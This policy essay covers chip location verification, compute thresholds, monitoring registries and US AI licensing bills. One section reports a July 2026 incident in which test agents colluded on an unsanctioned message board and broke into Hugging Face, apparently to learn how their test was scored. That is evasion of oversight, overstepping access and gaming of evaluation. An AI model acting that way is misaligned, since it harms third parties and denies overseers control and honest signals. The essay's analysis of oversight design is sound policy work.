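AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how to check a chip's location. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which answers with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers. An answer from Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

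The smuggler could instead extract the secret key that proves the chip's identity and use it on a computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. It is also unclear whether a chip that never answers is in China or broken.

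*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that delay checks would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining the checks with physical inspections. IAPS expected a software system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

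In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer, a government relations strategist, thinks tracking would create new security weaknesses and do little to stop Chinese developers. Hoefer would rather spend the effort on vetting customers, overseeing resellers and monitoring cloud companies. Better vetting would help, but it happens before or during a sale and cannot show where a chip went afterward. The US government had the same problem with secondhand computers in the 1990s.

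### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to detect diversion to forbidden countries. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement and let it choose among methods such as delay checks and inspections.

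Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the objection is sound, because a smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips to show the inspector.

The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

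On November 30 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out its chips, must use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States (Martin 2026, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delay and server data to judge whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This largely settles whether location checks are feasible, but not whether they would defeat a skilled smuggler.

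In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed and describes two companion bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

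### Features built into the chip

Other proposals would change the chip itself. A metering feature would count the operations a chip performs. With offline licensing, a chip would slow down or stop working unless it held a valid digital permit. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also suggests selling chips in fixed sets with slow connections to the outside, which would make it hard to combine the sets for a large training run.

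One metering design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a single supervising processor and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. However, engineers built these for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's built-in software could probably alter them.

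Nobody has built a working prototype that could support regulation. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting the feature into enough chips would take another four years. A company that began in December 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034.

### Thresholds and who may change them

| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Status in early December 2026 | Who may change the threshold |
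|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | European Commission, up or down |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Secretary of commerce, while the order was in force |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | In force | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Legislature |
| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | Bill | Secretary of energy may propose a new definition, but Congress must approve it |
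| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10²⁶ | Bill | Commerce Department official, upward only, with a review at least every two years |

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a federal testing program for advanced models. Its threshold would be even harder to change than the one in the 1997 law on computer exports, because a new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Under the 1997 law, a change took effect unless Congress acted to stop it.

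The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tells the official to consider advances in algorithms when setting the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the official raise it.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a task that needs a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today will need one trained with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years (10²⁶ / 27), well below even the EU's threshold.

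Threefold is close to a widely used 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the task would need 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations after three years. Epoch's range of five to 14 months gives between 7 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, so current progress may be faster or slower.

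Meanwhile developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

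The forecast first projected the total compute used for AI from two sources' estimates of annual growth, 3.4 times and 6.3 times. It gave the lower estimate three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1 times a year. It assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023.

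In that pattern, each tenfold range of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so there were about as many models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations as between 10²³ and 10²⁴. As the largest models grow, they add new ranges at the top, all above the old threshold.

The forecast has two main weaknesses. The list leaves out many less prominent models, so the true numbers may be higher, and some of the models would be outside a regulator's reach, such as those released only in China. Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. It would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

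A moving threshold works well for catching dangers from new abilities, since these usually appear first in the largest models. But it would miss models that could help someone make a dangerous virus once such models became cheap to train. Raising the threshold is therefore safe only if the abilities that fall below it are harmless or society has a defense against them. The FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule protects small companies from sudden new duties, but it leaves officials unable to respond if those abilities are dangerous and society has no defense.

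### Compute spent running a model

Training thresholds also miss abilities gained by using more compute after training. A developer can have a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then match one trained with 10²⁶.

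Using far more compute to answer each question is too expensive for a service with millions of users, but not for someone with one important problem. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 1,000 times as much compute costs $10. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer can replace 99.9% to 99.99% of the training compute, and the answer would cost $1,000 to $10,000. A criminal group or a foreign government could easily pay that.

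Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one both exclude compute used to run models. The paper still considers training thresholds useful for initially selecting models to examine. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count the compute used to run models toward the thresholds, but this would be difficult because a developer may not know in advance how much compute its customers will use.

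Cloud records and location checks partly fill this gap, since they cover chips used for either training or running a model. But to learn what a model is doing, a cloud company would have to inspect individual requests, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Inspecting requests would also miss small models that people run on their own computers.

### Who would own and fund the registry

CSET wants a single body to know each chip's intended location, even after the chip changes hands. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or an independent third party. Chip designers already have much of the data, but they profit from selling as many chips as possible. CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that check locations.

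A third party would depend on the program for its income. If it charged a fee per chip, hardly anyone would have a reason to question the cost. If the registry cost $20 million a year and covered five million chips, the fee would be $4 a year for a chip that might cost $30,000. Chip buyers would probably notice it even less than Swiss home buyers notice the cost of shelters. If Congress funded the registry from the general budget instead, legislators would have to review it every year, but they could also let it decay as they did the mask stockpile.

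Under CSET's proposal for a testing period, companies would first try their own methods, and BIS would then choose the best or keep several. This would make it less likely that one supplier became impossible to replace before anyone knew whether its system worked.

Compute monitoring could also end too early. Most of its political support comes from rivalry with China, and the Trump administration has at times relaxed chip restrictions. If a trade agreement ended the restrictions, Congress might close the registry even though the danger from powerful models remained. Supporters who want the registry for AI safety would be wise to write that purpose into the law now, with its own justification.

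### Other uses for the data

A location check reveals very little by itself. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, notes that checks would not show what a chip is computing, and that data center operators already record each chip's temperature and power use. A check that measures signal delay doesn't read any data, so the comparison some critics make to the Clipper Chip is weak. The Clipper Chip was an American proposal of the 1990s to give the government a way into encrypted messages.

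Location records combined with customer lists could show that a company had doubled its computing power and was probably about to train a large new model, which its competitors and investors would like to know. Tax officials could use them to look for undeclared equipment. Military planners could use a list of data centers to choose targets, and so could a foreign government that hacked the registry.

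Nvidia already collects some of this information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a news report that the company now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much computing power each one needs, before it allocates chips to them. This may help catch smugglers, but it also gives the dominant chip company a detailed view of its customers' business while chips are scarce and it decides who gets them.

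Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would propose "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing. The bill's definition of an adverse AI incident includes significant damage to "healthy labor markets" and economic competition, so from the start officials could use data from a program against catastrophes to study job losses or market power. Both are legitimate subjects, but Congress should decide separately whether they justify the monitoring.

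### What a quiet monitor proves

Chip smuggling is common. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it to senators in December 2026, and US authorities have hidden tracking devices in suspicious shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. A chip-location system should therefore produce real cases within months, and officials could use them to judge how well it works.

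A secret training run for a dangerous model would be much rarer than smuggling, and a monitor might go for decades without finding one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a run is under way. If the monitor detects 90% of hidden runs, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it detects only 30%, the chance is still about 15%. Officials can therefore conclude little from finding nothing unless they know the detection rate. They could not learn that rate by catching smugglers, because hiding a training run among legally owned chips requires different tricks.

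Officials could measure the monitor's detection rate by paying a skilled team to hide harmless training runs and publishing how many the monitor found. This would be much easier than testing BioWatch because it wouldn't require releasing anthrax, but it would take many tests. Even a monitor that misses one run in seven would have about a 5% chance of finding all of 20 hidden runs. Publishing the results would also show evaders that the monitor was weak, so officials might release only the totals and withhold the hiding methods that worked.

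### Limits on the monitor, and the case against an easy off switch

The simplest protection is to collect less. For export control, a system could report only whether a chip is in an approved country, not its address. Inspectors who wanted to follow up would then have to get the address from the owner, which would slow them down. Legal limits on how officials use the data matter more where they need detailed records. These limits work best if every search is logged and an independent body can read the log.

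Deleting data on a set date gives stronger protection than promising not to misuse it, because a later government cannot find new uses for records that no longer exist. But cases can take years, as the one over the IBM computers at Sarov did. Routine location records could reasonably be deleted after two or three years, except those for chips already under investigation.

Monitoring features built into hardware are harder to end than those in software, because a company can remove a location check with an update but a circuit stays in the chip for life. Designers could make a metering or licensing feature shut itself off on a set date unless the regulator sent a signed renewal, which would work like a sunset clause. They would also have to decide what the chip did if the renewal didn't arrive. If it kept running without restrictions, an accidental lapse would end the monitoring. If it stopped,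 a lapse could disable hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong.

The objection to making monitoring easy to switch off is that it may be off when it is needed. It could lapse by accident, as the chemical plant program did. An AI company could lobby to have it switched off just before training its most dangerous model, and a thief who learned to imitate the regulator's signal could switch it off on stolen chips.

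The objection is much stronger for hardware than for software. A government that ended location checks could probably restore them within months, as long as the chips still had their keys and someone had kept the landmark servers. If manufacturers stopped building meters into chips, getting them back into enough machines would take at least four years. If meters prove workable, it would therefore make sense to keep them in new chips but leave them inactive, and to require a public decision to turn them on. Hackers could attack even an inactive meter and governments could misuse it, so this is worth doing only if independent engineers have first tried hard to break the design.

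## Licensing AI developers

A licensing law would let officials stop a company from training a powerful AI model, because the company would need government permission to begin or continue. Chip registries and cloud records could show officials that the training was happening, but would give them no authority to stop it. Congress had passed no such licensing law by early December 2026. Several bills would create one, and they differ greatly in how easily a later government could change or end it.

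### What a license could cover

A government could license developers, training runs, releases or auditors:

- A developer license would cover a whole company. Officials would judge its security and management and could withdraw permission if these got worse, but they would not examine each model.
- A training license would cover one training run. It could stop a dangerous model before it existed, but officials would have to guess what the model would be able to do.
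- A release license would cover a finished model. Officials could test it first, although the company might already have used it internally for months.
- An auditor license would cover the private firms that check developers. Officials would approve these firms and leave most judgments about developers to them.

The FRONTIER Act would mainly license auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, and could not develop a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. This resembles a developer license, but the bill gives officials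 no grounds for refusing a complete statement.

Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. It is closer to a release license. Nobody could release a model above the bill's compute threshold without taking part in a federal testing program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a company could still release one that did badly.

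### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The release quotes alarming messages between agents, such as "We should obey collective", but METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

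The break-in changed the evidence for licensing because AI agents escaped a test, worked together and attacked another company, which a skeptic could previously have dismissed as speculation. Nobody has yet seen an AI system kill large numbers of people or permanently escape human control. The FRONTIER Act defines any loss of control over a frontier model as a "critical safety incident", whatever the damage. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The break-in fits the first definition, but its harm was below the threshold for the second.

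Incidents like this help to estimate how often companies lose control of their agents, but not how often that would lead to a catastrophe. If companies lose control three times a year and one incident in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one is 0.3%. If one in 100,000 would, the chance is 0.003%. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and licensing would avert 20% of the loss, licensing would be worth $300 million a year in the first case and $3 million in the second. Both sides can accept everything METR found and still disagree about whether licensing is worth its cost.

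The break-in also poses a problem for some licensing proposals. It happened during a test, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The attack went undiscovered for nearly two weeks, so the government might not have heard about it until more than two weeks after it began.

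### The case for prior permission

Supporters of licensing argue that companies should not be the only judges of their own models. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. Representative Greg Casar says food trucks face more regulation than AI.

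Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks Congress failed on social media by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Drawing on that experience, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for a law requiring independent monitors inside all AI companies, including those that would not volunteer.

Sanders's office also said in September 2026 that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken no meaningful steps to back up their promises to halt or delay work if their technology outpaced their safeguards. That judgment soon looked too harsh in OpenAI's case. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, and its competitors had no duty to pause. A licensing rule could hold all developers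 to the same standard, so that a careful company would not risk losing customers to a careless one by pausing alone.

Requiring permission in advance is most useful when a mistake is hard to undo. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, people can copy them, and nobody can retrieve the copies even if the company is later fined. The case for requiring permission is weaker if the company can shut the model down within minutes.

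### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that measures such as licensing concentrate powerful AI in a few companies. A flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone who relied on it. They would rather strengthen society's defenses, which help no matter who has the technology.

Licensing can also protect established companies from competition. If audits, staff and paperwork cost a developer $20 million a year, it would spend $60 million over three years. That is 1.2% of the $5 billion in revenue needed to enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but more than the revenue of a company just entering the middle tier. But such a company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so the cost would be at most 6% of its development spending. A cost of this size would favor large companies without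 keeping out a well-funded rival.

To spare newcomers, the act puts a company in the middle or top tier only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. Without revenue, it would face only the basic reporting duties. King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either test.

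Delay matters more for AI than for nuclear power. A six-month review takes up less than 1% of the life of a reactor that runs for 60 years, but half the useful life of a model that is outdated in a year. Technical standards can also go out of date quickly, and King thinks Congress would be wrong to write today's standards into law. He prefers to let auditors update their methods under government supervision.

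The most serious objection is that officials could misuse the power to refuse permission. An administration could hold back a company that had criticized it, help a rival with better connections, or block a model because of what it says about politics. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by restricting emergency orders to defined catastrophic risks. It also excludes harm from information available elsewhere in substantially similar form. But the secretary of commerce, a political appointee, would decide whether a risk was imminent, and a developer could wait weeks for a court to review the decision.

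### Three bills and their endings

Sanders and Casar announced a much stricter bill in September 2026. The table compares it with the two earlier ones.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No release without taking part in federal testing | Largest developers must hire licensed auditors; emergency orders can stop a model | No superintelligence; a pause in advanced AI development |
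| Who could change the rules | Congress must approve a new definition of the models covered | A Commerce Department official, within limits set by Congress | A new cabinet-level agency would write the rules |
| What would end them | The testing program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it | Emergency orders expire; the Act does not | The pause ends once the agency is running and has set rules; the ban is permanent |

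S. 2938 ends its testing program after seven years, but the duty to take part and the ban on releasing models without doing so are in a separate section with no end date. Read literally, the bill would then require companies to join a program that no longer existed before they could release a model. A court would probably conclude that the duty had ended too, but Congress could remove the doubt by giving both sections the same expiry date.

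The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. It relies instead on regular reviews and revocable licenses. The largest developers would each have to hire an auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. At least every six months, the auditor would report on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, sending the report to the government and the company at the same time. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's license if, among other things, the auditor lost its independence, failed to follow its own plan or used methods that new technology had made obsolete.

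The power to revoke an auditor's approval for using obsolete methods is valuable because it removes outdated checks without waiting for Congress. It would be hard to use if there were only two or three auditors, since the clients of the one that lost its approval would suddenly need another. The bill therefore asks the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many auditors exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

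King expects competition between auditors to encourage excellence, because developers would avoid any that were slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers would choose and pay their own auditors, and they would also have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The risk of losing their license gives auditors a reason to be strict. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed auditors immune from claims over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, the law that protects vaccine makers.

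The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is also weak, because auditors would ask only whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the expected benefits were $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, any chance of catastrophe below 10% would pass. The company would not have to spend even $1 million to halve that chance. Under a better standard, auditors would also ask whether each further safeguard was worth its cost.

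The superintelligence bill would be the hardest to end. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This might cover systems already in use, depending on how officials read "broad range". Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

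In 2025 the Trump administration left the White House pandemic office almost empty, and the law could not force it to staff the office. If an administration neglected the new AI agency in the same way, the pause in that bill would continue, because it has no fixed length. AI companies would therefore have good reason to want the agency staffed. But an agency that favored the pause could prolong it by writing its rules slowly.

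### An emergency order from start to finish

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the most detailed time limits of any of these powers. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, first by a provisional order and then by a final one. Suppose the July text is law and a model has repeatedly broken out of its developer's test environment:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
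|---|---|
| March 1 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| March 4 | Deadline for sending a copy to Congress |
| March 11 | The developer requests a hearing on the last day allowed |
| April 10 | Deadline for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| April 12 | The secretary issues a final order with a written finding |
| July 11 | The final order expires |

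The provisional order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

Without a final order, the provisional order would have expired on April 15, after 45 days, or seven days after the secretary's decision on the hearing, whichever came first. If the secretary had decided on March 25, for example, a final order would have had to follow by April 1. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

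Before the final order, the developer could go to court only to argue that the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. After that, a federal court in Washington could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would remain in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could carry up to ten years in prison.

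Suppose the developer fixes the problem in May and applies on May 20 to have the order lifted. The secretary must answer by June 3 and must lift the order if the developer has met the stated conditions. If the order stays in place, it ends on July 11 unless the secretary renews it with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A renewal on that day could last until October 9.

The secretary could renew the order any number of times. The border expulsions under Title 42 lasted 1,147 days. An AI order of that length would need 12 renewals, each requiring a written finding and open to challenge in court. These requirements are an obstacle to keeping an order out of habit, but the secretary who imposed the order would also make the findings. The secretary must consult the department's new AI security official but does not need that official's agreement.

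### Would a testing program become permanent regulation?

Opponents of S. 2938 could reasonably fear that its testing program would grow into something much larger, because the bill requires planning for such an expansion. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and it would update the plan every year. It would also develop options for managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". By its seventh year, the program would have staff, contractors and several versions of the plan for permanent oversight.

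But the Energy Department could not put the plan into effect unless Congress passed another law, and by then Congress would have test results that it lacks today. Openly asking for a plan is better than letting a testing office gradually acquire regulatory powers. The objection would be stronger if the plan had to come only from the people running the tests, who have an interest in the program's future. The bill could reduce that problem by asking an outside body for a second opinion that includes the case for closing the program.

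Supporters of a permanent program can reply that a fixed expiry could remove safeguards just as AI systems become more dangerous. If the harm that testing averts doubled each year, testing would avert slightly more harm in the eighth year than in the first seven combined (128 units compared with 127, if it averts 1 unit in the first year), so a lapse after seven years would be badly timed. If new defenses instead halved the danger each year, testing in the eighth year would avert less than 1% as much harm as in the first seven combined.

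Because nobody knows in 2026 which of these is closer to the truth, it makes sense to schedule a decision without making closure automatic. Congress has let useful programs lapse over unrelated quarrels, so it would be risky to let a testing program that companies must join before release depend on a single vote in its seventh year.

### Licensing without a law

The executive branch has already moved toward licensing. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary system for federal agencies to assess frontier models and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. Mills describes this as the first use of export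 controls on model weights.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December, approval before release was in effect the administration's approach. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Such arrangements can respond quickly to an incident like the one in July. But informal approval lacks the hearings and expiry dates that the FRONTIER Act would require, and companies may be reluctant to challenge officials whose approval they will need again. The act's July text would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

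### The bills of late 2026

Trahan has published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, although she says they are still talking. The biggest change is that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft, from June, that would have overridden state rules for three years. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing that override. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on fewer subjects, such as audits and incident reports, but with no time limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of the July override.

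Jacobs, Maloy and the Democrat Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft text about two weeks later. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government would place evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research.

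Testing models before internal use is better than only licensing their release, because the agents in July did their damage before any release. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, while the emergency power to stop a model would start almost immediately. For more than a year, the government could halt models without the new testing system to inform its decisions.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system in which every advanced model needed approval before release. Independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, because it has no binding federal safety standards.

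Senate leaders were working on a separate proposal in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They had not published a text, and negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

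None of these bills was close to becoming law in early December. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. A lack of public support is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since 91% of Americans in a poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) said the country should have safety guardrails for AI.

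### What the terms would and would not prevent

Time limits on individual orders do little to stop the wider system from becoming entrenched. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would gain customers legally required to hire them, and the largest developers might come to value rules that their smaller rivals found expensive. The Commerce Department would have to review its safety rules every year and its thresholds every two years, but both would stay in force if the reviews changed nothing. The program in S. 2938 would need a vote to continue, which would make entrenchment less likely, but officials could not adjust its definition of advanced AI without a vote of Congress.

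The FRONTIER Act is better protected against mission creep because its emergency powers cover only catastrophic risks, whereas the testing program in S. 2938 would also collect data on harm to competition and labor markets. When Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, she said the bill was "built to adapt as the technology changes". That flexibility is useful if officials can change only the testing methods, but it allows mission creep if they can also add to the kinds of harm they test for.

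Some terms deal well with the preparedness paradox. When deciding whether to lift an emergency order, the secretary must ask whether the model would present an imminent catastrophic risk "if the order were rescinded". Months without an accident while a model is switched off therefore don't show whether it is safe. S. 2938 would have testers attack models with methods at least as strong as those they expect in the real world. If they also tested models with the safeguards removed, they could learn whether a year without accidents was due to the safeguards or whether the models were harmless without them.

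From 2028, the FRONTIER Act would also require an annual report to Congress on critical safety incidents, with company names removed. If reported incidents became rarer, readers could not tell from the report whether audits had worked or companies had become worse at noticing incidents. The second is a serious possibility, given OpenAI's delay in July. Auditors could test for it by staging harmless escapes and measuring how long each company took to notice, but the bill's July text does not specifically require this.

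The bills offer less protection against early dismantling. A later administration could leave the FRONTIER Act's new office understaffed or be slow to license auditors. The duty to hire an auditor would not begin until a year after the first license, so an administration could block the duty by never issuing a license. Under the July text, most states could not have filled the gap with their own audit rules, because the federal override would have remained in force. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, providing a backup that does not depend on who runs the Commerce Department.
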